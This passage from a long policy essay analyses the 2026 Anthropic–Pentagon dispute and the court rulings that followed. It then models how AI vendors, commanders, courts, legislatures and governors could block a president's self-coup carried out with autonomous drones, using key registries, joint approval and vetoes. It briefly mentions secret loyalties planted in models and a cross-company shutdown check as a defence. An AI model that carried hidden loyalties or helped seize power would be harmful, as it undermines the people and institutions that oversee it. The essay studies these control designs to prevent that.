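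Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

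Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, set out the department's reasons in a memo dated 2 March. He warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and wrote that it wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He later traced the second claim to a meeting where, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic then gave evidence that it had no way to interfere with a deployed model, and the department stopped arguing that it did.

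To stop a self-coup in progress, a vendor would need this power to shut down a model in use. The department treated even the possibility of such a power as a threat to national security, and Anthropic did not claim that it should have it. Amodei wrote that military decisions belong to the department, not to private companies.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" in that deal "safety theater". He was describing a rival's product, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California did not examine OpenAI's terms. If officials followed Hegseth's January order, the contract allows any lawful use, whatever safeguards come with it.

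According to a law firm's alert on Mondaq, a legal news site, affected contractors certified that they did not use Claude, rebuilt internal tools around other models and made commitments to replacement vendors, while rival companies promoted their models for defence and classified work.

Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC report that the US military kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that US forces had also used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. These operations may well have stayed within the contract, since Anthropic objected to only two uses. But the company could not have checked this itself, and asking was risky. In his memo, Michael held it against Anthropic that its leadership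 had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic filed two lawsuits because the department had relied on two laws. One, on defence procurement, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers similar risks from "any person".

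Judge Rita Lin heard the first case in California. On 26 March she issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the government from carrying out the February directives and the designation under the procurement law. The injunction did not require the department to use Claude or prevent it from moving to other vendors.

The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit heard the second case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces an order of 8 April in which Judges Henderson, Katsas and Rao refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they thought that financial harm to one company weighed less than the danger of judges managing how the department obtains vital AI during a war. After these two decisions,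 MeriTalk reported, Anthropic could not work on defence contracts but could work with other agencies. Defence contractors could still use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims. She held that the procurement law is aimed at covert sabotage, and that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism without first giving it a chance to respond. The department's own conduct counted against it, because Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the same model he then called a risk, and Michael had emailed the company the day after the designation to say that they were "very close" to a deal.

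On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the department, with Henderson dissenting. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority pointed to restrictions that had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The majority also found that the department acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

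The two rulings are partly compatible. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority distinguished Lin's reasoning instead of rejecting it, because the 2018 Act defines risk more broadly and does not require hostile intent. The rulings are much harder to reconcile on motive. Lin found that the department would not have taken these measures without Anthropic's public criticism.

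The majority's view of training matters more for vendor independence than who won the case. The judges concluded that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even though the company cannot access the model afterwards. Yet training is the only restriction that keeps working by itself on a classified network. If the ruling stands, a vendor that trains its model to refuse something the department considers lawful gives the department a reason to exclude it. A vendor whose model refused only unlawful orders might avoid exclusion, since the department asked only for lawful uses, but the department would be the first to decide which orders were lawful.

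On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

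On the same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities". He said the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which are broader restrictions than the two bans in the court record.

Even if Anthropic won completely, the department could still buy from another vendor. Lin wrote that nobody disputed the department's right to choose its own vendor. Courts may protect a vendor from punishment for refusing, but neither of these courts gave a vendor any right to decide how the military uses AI.

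### Who should decide how the military uses a model

Anthropic gave both technical and political reasons for its limits. Amodei told Michael that the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. This is similar to an aircraft manufacturer's warning not to exceed a certain speed, which an air force would be foolish to ignore.

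The political reason was that AI makes possible surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing law. For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of records, too many for its staff to read, and a model might combine them into a profile of every citizen. Anthropic's engineers may see this danger early, but they have no special authority to say how much surveillance a country should accept. The company was asking the department to accept a limit that Congress had not imposed.

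The department holds that public officials should decide how the military acts within the law. Voters can remove a president and Congress can pass a stricter surveillance law, but neither chose Anthropic's management. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a vendor taking on essential military work while reserving control over lawful uses, because this creates uncertainty during operations. An officer tracking a suspected attacker should not have to wonder whether the vendor would call the tracking mass surveillance.

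This argument is strong for ordinary military operations but much weaker in a self-coup, because the officials who decide what is lawful are the ones breaking the law. Still, it is hard to give a vendor a power that exists only during a self-coup. A vendor's chief executive who can stop an unlawful operation can usually stop a lawful one too, or threaten to stop it to get a better contract.

Anthropic's two bans would also only partly cover a self-coup. Drones that surround a parliament and keep its members inside without firing might not count as lethal autonomous warfare. A contract written with self-coups in mind could forbid any use of the system against legislators, judges or election officials. Publicly refusing that term would probably embarrass a government more than refusing a limit on weapons, but the vendor would still have trouble enforcing the term.

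### When vendors can replace each other

Hegseth's remark about other vendors points to a problem that would remain even if Anthropic won every case. Suppose each of three vendors has an independent 50 per cent chance of refusing to help with an order. If any one vendor's system is enough to carry out the order, the vendors block it only when all three refuse, which has a probability of 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent. If the order needs all three systems, a single refusal blocks it, and the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent.

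Carrying out an order might require all three vendors if one supplies a fleet's flight software, another the model that recognises people and vehicles, and a third the command software. If the second vendor refuses, the fleet cannot find its targets. But if the first vendor also makes a recognition model, and the president's engineers can install it in an afternoon, the refusal delays the order by only an afternoon. If any willing vendor could take over any job this quickly, one willing vendor would be enough, and the chance of blocking the order would fall from 87.5 to 12.5 per cent.

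Most real cases would fall somewhere in between. Let r be the probability that the president can replace a refusing vendor in time, provided that at least one other vendor is willing to help. Treating each replacement as independent, the order succeeds with probability

(1 + 3r + 3r²) / 8.

The 1 stands for the case in which no vendor refuses. The 3r covers the three cases in which one vendor refuses and the president replaces it. The 3r² covers the three cases in which two refuse and the president replaces both. If all three refuse, nobody can replace them.

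| Chance of replacing a refusing vendor in time | Chance that the vendors block the order |
|---|---|
| 0% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 59.4% |
| 90% | 23.4% |
| 100% | 12.5% |

The value of r depends on how long a replacement takes and how long the president can wait. The department allowed itself six months to replace Claude. Index.vn describes Anthropic as having been the only provider of AI models on the government's classified networks, and if that is right, the department may have had no substitute ready there. Six months is far too long for a president who wants to stop a vote the same day, but it hardly matters to one who plans a year ahead. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* recommends a common output format, which would shorten the time needed to replace a model.

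The vendors' refusals are also unlikely to be independent. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, presumably for other AI companies and contractors. Suppose that example lowers two vendors' chances of refusing from 50 to 20 per cent, while the third's stays at 50. If one system is enough to carry out the order, the chance of blocking it falls from 12.5 to 2 per cent (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the order needs all three systems, the chance of blocking it falls from 87.5 to 68 per cent.

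Vendors might support each other instead. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. If three vendors always made the same choice and refused half the time, they would block an order half the time, even if any one of their systems could carry it out. A limit shared by every leading vendor would therefore be much harder to get around than a limit kept by one company. By Hegseth's account, the vendors shared no such limit in February.

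States still have good reasons to want replaceable models. A vendor can go bankrupt, fall behind its competitors, raise its prices or lose control of its systems to a hacker. It may even have planted a secret loyalty in its model. Losing a supplier suddenly is disruptive even when the government causes the loss, as the contractors who had to rebuild their tools without Claude learned. Being able to switch vendors quickly helps with all of these problems, but it makes it just as easy to replace a vendor that refuses to help with a self-coup.

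Slowing replacement would be a partial compromise. A state could keep the right to replace any vendor within six months, which is soon enough to deal with high prices or slow progress, but make overnight replacement very difficult. A hacked or failing system would need to be replaced faster in wartime, so someone other than the president would have to approve emergency replacements.

Premise 3 therefore holds for a model like Claude on a classified network, where the vendor cannot stop the model and the department can buy another. It would be false for a fleet that needed a weekly licence key from its vendor, if no other company could replace the software before the current key expired. The vendor could ground that fleet by not issuing the next key. Few governments would buy such a fleet, because a spy who stole the keys could ground it in a war, and the vendor's chief executive could use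 the same power in a coup.

### What a vendor stands to lose

Even a vendor that the president could not replace would need a motive to resist. An AI vendor has less reason than a palace guard to fear that the winner will disband it, because a president will still need somebody to repair the drones and train new models after a self-coup. In this respect, the vendor is closer to Niger's army in 2023.

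A vendor's revenue can give it a reason to keep a limit or to drop it. Anthropic told the US District Court for the Northern District of California that the government's measures could cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the department, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic was seeking an injunction, so it had some reason to choose high figures. Still, Hegseth had spelled out the threat before Amodei refused, so a vendor will sometimes accept a large commercial risk to keep a limit.

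Anthropic could afford to refuse partly because it had many other customers. The government's lawyers cited April and June reports that its revenue was growing, but Lin gave them little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company. A vendor that sold only to the military might not have survived refusing. Anthropic's position may also change. It listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, and its new shareholders may be less willing to give up government business than its founders were.

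Fear of prosecution can lead a vendor to help with a self-coup as well as to refuse. Executives who help may go to prison if the coup fails, but those who refuse may face a president who controls the prosecutors, as Trump's threat of criminal consequences suggests. Which danger seems greater depends largely on who they expect to win, so the vendor may join the side that looks stronger, as the officers do in Singh's account.

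Employees may resist the government more firmly than their company does. Thirty-eight people from major AI companies told Lin's court that the government's actions threatened professional debate about the catastrophic misuse of AI. Engineers who feel strongly about this might resign or refuse to work on a new model. Their refusal matters most before the company delivers the model and whenever the government needs it retrained, because they have much less influence over a model that already runs without them.

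A vendor close to the president might help carry out a self-coup because it expected to take over its competitors' contracts afterwards. In his leaked memo, Amodei claimed that Anthropic was out of favour partly because it had not supported Trump. He had an interest in making that claim, and Lin's finding of retaliation concerned the company's public criticism. Anthropic was also not at odds with the whole government. In April, while its lawsuits were under way, the company held what it called productive talks at the White House about Mythos, its new model for cybersecurity work.

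A president planning a self-coup could also choose compliant vendors in advance, by giving contracts to companies that accepted every use of their AI and dropping those that objected. This might take several years. Nobody would have to obey or refuse an unlawful order in that time, and each decision could look like ordinary procurement.

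## Which people would have to stay independent

A president who can choose compliant vendors over several years can also choose compliant officials. So it is not enough to count the people who hold some power over an AI force on the day of a self-coup, because the president may have appointed all of them.

An *independent principal* is a person who controls a force, or something the force cannot run without, and whom the tasking authority cannot quickly dismiss, replace or bypass. A *rival principal* is an independent principal who also stands to lose if the tasking authority seizes power. Five tests help to tell whether somebody is an independent principal, and the colonel who commands fleet B can serve as a test case.

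- **Removal.** Who can dismiss the colonel, and how soon could a successor take over? If the president can arrange both in an afternoon, a refusal costs the president an afternoon.
- **Money.** Who pays the colonel and the fleet's bills? Cutting off money works more slowly than dismissal, but a patient president can use it.
- **Sight.** What can the colonel see? An officer who receives only a list of coordinates may not notice that they surround the parliament.
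- **Physical control.** What happens if the colonel says no? If the colonel holds the only working key or the ammunition, the fleet stays where it is. If the colonel only has a right to be consulted, the fleet can leave without the consultation.
- **Replacement by AI.** Could software do the colonel's job? If so, the president needs the colonel only because a rule requires one.

Failing one test badly can cancel good results on the other four. A judge with life tenure is very hard to remove but doesn't control the keys or fuel. A mechanic may have access to both, but an employer can usually dismiss a mechanic the same day. A state would probably have to combine the judge's job security with the mechanic's physical control, for example by building a fleet that cannot take off without the judge's signature.

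### Interest or commitment

James Madison wanted officials to have selfish reasons to resist each other. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote in Federalist No. 51, a 1788 essay defending the proposed US Constitution. He proposed to tie each official's interest to the rights of the office, so that senators, for example, would defend the Senate because their own importance depended on it. He also wanted each branch to have as little say as possible in appointing members of the others, and not to depend on them for pay. These conditions are roughly the removal and money tests. He made an exception for appointing judges, partly because permanent tenure soon ends their dependence on whoever chose them.

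This scheme is attractive because it does not require good people. Even after a president replaces one senator with another, the new senator would still lose power if the Senate closed.

But interests can change. A senator from the president's party may expect to become a minister after the self-coup, and may value that more than a Senate seat. Niger's army had its own commanders, but it seems to have had little to lose from the presidential guard's coup.

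Professional norms have also restrained armed forces without any rivalry. Davidson told AXRP that Trump had friction with the US military when he wanted its help against certain protests. The South Korean officers who obstructed Yoon were his subordinates, not his rivals. Duty can be the reason to resist that Premise 1 requires, so independent principals do not strictly have to be rivals.

Norms are less reliable when only a few people have to comply, because a president can screen a few people more carefully than anyone could screen a whole army. Suppose half of all officers would refuse an unlawful order on principle, and the order needs the approval of all five members of a panel. If the president picks the five at random, the chance that all five comply is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. If the president can judge candidates correctly four times in five and appoints only those who seem compliant,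 each appointee has an 80 per cent chance of complying, and the chance that all five comply rises to 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

Automation moves power from the whole army to the panel. When a self-coup needs thousands of willing soldiers, their commitment to law may be enough to prevent it. A panel of five also needs either an interest in resisting or to be appointed by someone other than the president. Outside appointment is probably more useful, since it protects principled members as well as ambitious ones.

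### Two ways to divide command

Forethought describes two designs that would stop one person from commanding too many autonomous weapons. In the separate-units design, lower-ranking officers each control a small group of weapons, and a general can move a large force only through them, which preserves part of the old chain of command. In the joint-approval design, a large group of weapons can act as one force, but orders to it take effect only after several people approve them. Bigger changes in objective could need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

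The designs differ most in what happens when people do nothing. Suppose ten colonels each command 100 drones, and each colonel has an independent 20 per cent chance of helping the president. If 100 drones are enough to close the legislature while the other 900 stay on the ground, the president needs only one colonel, and the chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. If every order instead needs approval from six of the ten colonels, the president's chance of getting enough of them falls to about 0.6 per cent.

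This comparison is unfair to separate units in one respect, because a colonel with 100 drones might send them to defend the legislature, which someone who only approves orders cannot do. But a colonel who disapproves of a self-coup may still wait to see who wins. Waiting helps the president if the colonel commands a separate unit, but it blocks the president if orders need the colonel's approval.

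Joint approval can also block lawful orders. Suppose each of five approvers would approve a lawful order 95 per cent of the time and an order that furthers a self-coup 50 per cent of the time. They might fail to approve a lawful order because they are asleep, out of contact or unconvinced. The last column shows the results if the president has already replaced two of the five with loyalists who approve everything.

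| Approvals needed | Lawful orders blocked | Self-coup orders blocked | Self-coup orders blocked, with two loyalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 4 of 5 | 2.3% | 81% | 50% |
| 5 of 5 | 22.6% | 97% | 87.5% |

Few armies would accept a rule that blocks more than a fifth of lawful orders. Requiring four approvals looks like a reasonable compromise, but replacing two of the approvers weakens the rule as much as lowering the requirement to three. Protecting approvers from dismissal therefore matters at least as much as choosing how many must approve.

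Davidson suggests building a version of joint approval into robots, with one company's AI controlling a robot and another company's AI able to shut it down. He offers this as a defence against secret loyalties. It helps against the president only if someone else commands the AI that can shut the robot down.

### The dismissed commander

A president can dismiss the commander of a human palace guard by decree, but the decree works only if the guardsmen act on it. The commander may have recruited and promoted many of them, and they may keep following him. General Tchiani, whom President Bazoum was reportedly about to dismiss, detained Bazoum instead. Part of a human commander's hold on the unit does not depend on his office, which makes him both a stronger check and a greater danger.

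The colonel who commands fleet B may control it only through a secret digital key stored on a card. The drones check the signature on each order against a list of valid keys. If the colonel refuses to surround the parliament, the president's office can delete the colonel's key and add the deputy's in a few minutes. The drones have no equivalent of a soldier's loyalty to an old commander.

If the deputy refuses too, the president can try the next officer. Richard Nixon did something similar in October 1973, when he wanted to get rid of the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned rather than obey, his deputy also refused, and the third-ranking official carried out the order the same evening. Suppose nine officers in ten would refuse the order to surround the parliament, and each replacement takes ten minutes. The president would meet nine refusals on average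 before finding a willing officer, so even officers this principled would delay the order by about an hour and a half. South Korea's National Assembly needed more than two and a half hours from Yoon's announcement to its vote.

Whoever maintains the list of keys therefore really commands fleet B. The legislature could appoint a registrar to maintain it, so that the president could not change the list alone. Engineers could also split the power to sign orders among five people, so that any three of them, but no fewer, can produce a valid signature.

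Another approach is to make dismissal fast and replacement slow. The president could suspend the colonel at once, which would ground fleet B, but a successor's key would work only after a legislative committee had confirmed the successor. The president could then stop a treacherous colonel but couldn't immediately install an obedient one. To keep the fleet flying in a war, the committee could confirm two deputies in advance, though it would have to choose them as carefully as the colonel.

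The drawback of this protection is that a president who can ground fleet B can also keep it from resisting fleet A. The colonel can therefore veto fleet B's use in a self-coup but cannot use the fleet to stop one.

A colonel who lives on the base and has locked up the ammunition keeps some control after the card is cancelled, because somebody still has to come and take the keys, and the colonel may object. A colonel who sends orders from an office in another city has only the card, and loses control when it is cancelled. None of these measures holds if the president can order engineers to rewrite or retrain the software that enforces them.

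### Governors and the National Guard

The US National Guard is an armed force under divided control. Each state's Guard normally answers to its governor, but in certain circumstances the president can call it into federal service, and the governor loses command. Under an intermediate arrangement known as Title 32, the federal government pays for a deployment but governors keep command of their troops.

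In June 2025, Trump called 4,000 California Guard soldiers into federal service during unrest over immigration enforcement in Los Angeles. Governor Gavin Newsom had not agreed, and California sued. According to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026), a district judge quickly blocked the deployment, but three appeals judges suspended his order and said that courts owed the president "a great level of deference".

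In October 2025 Trump called up 300 members of the Illinois Guard, and the government also sent federalised Texas Guard members to Chicago. Lower courts blocked the deployment, and on 23 December the U.S. Supreme Court refused to lift the block in *Trump v. Illinois* (2025). The majority read the law as probably allowing such a call-up only when the regular military cannot execute the laws, and only in situations where the military could legally execute them, which the majority called exceptional. The ruling was preliminary and left open how far courts can review a president's findings of fact.

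On 23 October 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one in the California case that the 2025 National Guard call-up was unlawful. In *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, Somin (2026) thinks the decision is important because it gives the president only limited deference, but notes that it has little immediate effect because the deployment had ended months earlier.

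These deployments show how divided control works when the parties disagree, though none was a self-coup. Governors are well protected against removal because the president cannot dismiss them, but their physical control is weaker. A call-up is the legal counterpart of cancelling the colonel's card, and California's soldiers moved to federal command while the courts considered whether the order was valid. The Supreme Court ruled about six months after the Los Angeles call-up, and the appeals judges gave their final view about ten months after that.

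Suppose California owned a fleet of armed drones, and a federal call-up of the fleet led to a lawsuit. A default setting in the drones' software would determine who commanded them until the case ended, even if Congress left the statute unchanged. The governor would lose command during that time if the software transferred control as soon as the call-up arrived, but would keep it if the software required a court's approval first.

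Governors may also have trouble seeing what their troops are doing. In 2026 several Democratic governors sent Guard members to Washington under Title 32 for the country's 250th anniversary. Michigan Public's *In a first since Trump deployed the guard to D.C* (2026) quotes Randy Manner, a retired general, as saying that a governor is legally responsible for these troops but doesn't necessarily have a clear view of their daily tasks. The federal task force patrolling the city included them in its published troop count. According to NPR's *Michigan governor threatens to pull troops from D.C* (2026), Governor Gretchen Whitmer objected to the inclusion of Michigan's troops, while the task force said that the count did not change anyone's mission. WNYC's *Minnesota is pulling troops early from D.C., as pressure grows on Michigan* reports that the US Marshals Service had deputised all the state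 troops in the count as special police.

Minnesota's early withdrawal shows that a governor who keeps command can at least bring troops home. *Newly elected Democratic governors could bring troops home* (Dempsey and Jaime, 2026) reports that 662 Guard members in Washington were from six states that had just elected Democratic governors in November 2026. The new governors could recall them, but the administration could look for ways to continue the deployment.

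The president would still have other forces. Thousands of Guard members have served in Washington since August 2025, and the Pentagon has extended the mission to January 2029, according to *Hegseth Authorizes National Guard To Use Military Vehicles, Boats, Patrol Cars* (Frudd, 2026). A district judge ruled against the deployment in November 2025, but an appeals court let the troops stay while the case continued and did not hear arguments until October 2026. The District of Columbia has no governor, so its own Guard reports to Trump through the secretary of the Army and Hegseth (The Intercept, 2025). A self-coup would probably happen in the capital, the only place where the local Guard already answers to the president.

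Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the outcome in the Illinois case on narrower grounds. In his reading, the ruling does not affect the Insurrection Act or the president's long-claimed power to protect federal staff and property with regular troops, and it might even lead presidents to use the regular military more. Similarly, governors with their own drones could keep them out of a self-coup, but that would matter little if the president's own fleet could carry it out alone.

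### What each body would have to control

Governors are only one possible group of independent principals. Each group would need control of something specific, and each is likely to fail a different test.

| Candidate | What they would have to control | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders of separate AI units | Keys that the president cannot reassign alone, and preferably the ammunition | Removal |
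| Officials who jointly approve orders | Signatures without which no large group of weapons moves | Removal |
| Courts | A signature that the weapons need before use inside the country | Sight and physical control |
| Legislatures | A licence for domestic use that lapses unless they renew it | Physical control |
| Regional governments | Their own machines, bases, keys and maintenance budget | Money, and the president's other forces |
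| Technicians | Fuel, batteries, ammunition and spare parts | Replacement by AI |

A court can check AI forces without drones of its own, but only if delay keeps those forces from acting. In the Los Angeles case, the troops would stay under federal command unless judges stopped the deployment and higher courts let that ruling stand. If AI weapons needed a court's signature before they could operate inside the country, they would stay on the ground while a case was undecided.

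Judges would also need better information than the government's lawyers may give them. According to the Los Angeles Times, appeals judges who sided with Trump over a deployment in Portland relied partly on data the Justice Department later admitted was false. A court with a veto over AI forces should be able to read the weapons' logs, and its technical staff would have to check them for tampering.

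Emergencies are a serious problem for advance approval. In his Illinois opinion, Kavanaugh imagines a mob about to storm a federal courthouse in Philadelphia, with too few police on hand and the regular military too far away. A rule that makes the president wait for a judge's approval would be especially hard to follow if the judge were inside that courthouse. Letting the president act alone for 48 hours could solve this problem, but it would also allow enough time for an entire self-coup, since Yoon's martial law lasted only about six hours.

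It would be safer to limit emergency orders by size and place. Two local officials might be able to send 30 machines to protect a courthouse, while a deployment of 1,000 would need approval from a panel of judges. No emergency order would let machines approach the legislature without the consent of its presiding officers. Thirty machines could still seize something important, but the president could not use an emergency order to move the whole fleet.

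Legislators are closest to what Madison had in mind, since closing the legislature takes away their power. They usually exert control through funding, which works slowly. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, and a self-coup may take only a day. A software licence could work faster. For example, the drones' authority to operate inside the country could lapse every 30 days unless an officer of the legislature renewed it, and legislators could cancel it early.

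Troops can prevent a vote by surrounding the parliament, as Yoon's soldiers tried to do. A small cross-party committee, with members in different cities, should therefore be able to cancel the licence remotely. Its members would need to know when to act. Forethought recommends that legislators from all major parties receive information about who uses military AI and for what, and this committee would be a natural recipient.

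### Holding a force and holding a veto

People who control separate forces may fight each other, and people who hold vetoes may stop the state from acting. These dangers are not equally bad. De Bruin found that new forces can provoke coups and that counterweights can turn coups into civil wars, but these findings apply mainly to the danger of fighting.

A separate force can also serve someone who is breaking the law. In September 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock, although a federal court had ordered the school to admit them. Later that month President Eisenhower took the Arkansas Guard under federal command and sent regular Army paratroopers to escort the students. A rule that let governors keep their forces until every lawsuit ended would have helped Newsom in 2025, but also the governor of Arkansas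 in 1957.

Someone who holds only a veto cannot start a coup or surround a school. The worst they can do is keep forces out of action when the country needs them, which can be very harmful. In the old Polish parliament, a single deputy could end a session and cancel its decisions, and neighbouring powers bribed deputies to do so. A country that required five signatures before its drones could respond to an invasion would give an enemy a good reason to bribe or kill one of the five signatories.

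Applying the veto only inside the country would avoid most of this harm. Drones at the border could respond to an attack under the normal chain of command, but would need joint approval to enter the capital. A president might claim that protesters were foreign agents, so the rule should depend on where the machines are, not on whom the president says they are facing. Sending them to defend the capital from an enemy attack would then require approval under fire, which is a real drawback, though human troops and air defences could respond in the meantime.

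Vetoes over the domestic use of AI forces seem a better first choice than rival fleets. Two fleets with separate commanders could start fighting within minutes over a misunderstanding, whereas there is usually time to correct a mistaken veto.

But a veto, like a drone's refusal, stops only the forces it covers. A state that relied on vetoes would have to extend them to every force large enough to seize the capital, including police robots and machines it could quickly arm. It might miss one, so there is still a case for keeping some human troops whom the president cannot command alone, even though they add a risk of fighting.

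### When the state no longer needs people

Technicians have considerable power over today's drones simply because somebody has to do the work. Suppose the president wants 200 small drones over the parliament at all times, and each battery lasts 30 minutes. The drones need 400 fresh batteries an hour. If a technician can change 20 an hour, the president needs 20 technicians, and the operation ends within half an hour if they all walk out.

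But twenty willing people are much easier to find than several hundred willing soldiers. Commercial docking stations can already recharge some small drones without a technician. Once machines also repair the drones and load their weapons, the remaining hangar crew will no longer be able to ground the drones by refusing to work.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a much broader version of this argument. States serve their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and staff the police and army. AI could remove that need. The paper compares states in that position to those that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can use the money to keep important supporters loyal.

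If they are right, the danger extends beyond technicians. A legislature's control of taxes constrains a president less if the profits of AI companies fund the government, and a judge's ruling has less force if no clerk, police officer or soldier has to carry it out. All the people in the table above could keep their offices but gradually lose the ability to make anyone comply.

Designers can deliberately make AI forces depend on particular people. A fleet that will not enter the capital without three people's signatures depends on those people, even if software could read the orders faster. This dependence does not come from the value of their labour, so better AI does not automatically remove it. However, it lasts only as long as somebody can prevent the president from ordering a new fleet built without the requirement. The signatories would need allies who inspect the factories and control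 purchases, and those allies would also have to pass the five tests.

Such protections are probably easier to win while the state still needs people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that some agreements to share power are feasible only if work on them begins before AI greatly accelerates technological change. Forethought adds that leaders who do not yet know who will be in a position to seize power have good reason to limit everyone's power, and that powerful people who gain a say in decisions will resist losing it. Norway offers some encouragement because it was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. But Norway still needs its citizens' work and taxes, so its experience cannot show whether democratic institutions would survive if the state no longer needed them.

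States can also choose to keep needing people for certain tasks. Forethought tentatively suggests a ban on using fully autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers would deal with an insurrection at home. A president planning a self-coup would then have to persuade soldiers to take part, as Yoon had to.

Kulveit and colleagues expect military competition to push states towards replacing people. A state that kept human pilots on its front line might lose a war. That pressure is weaker at home, because soldiers guarding a parliament do not have to match a foreign army's speed. The ban would still need enforcement, because drones stationed at the border could reach the capital within hours if the president alone held their keys.
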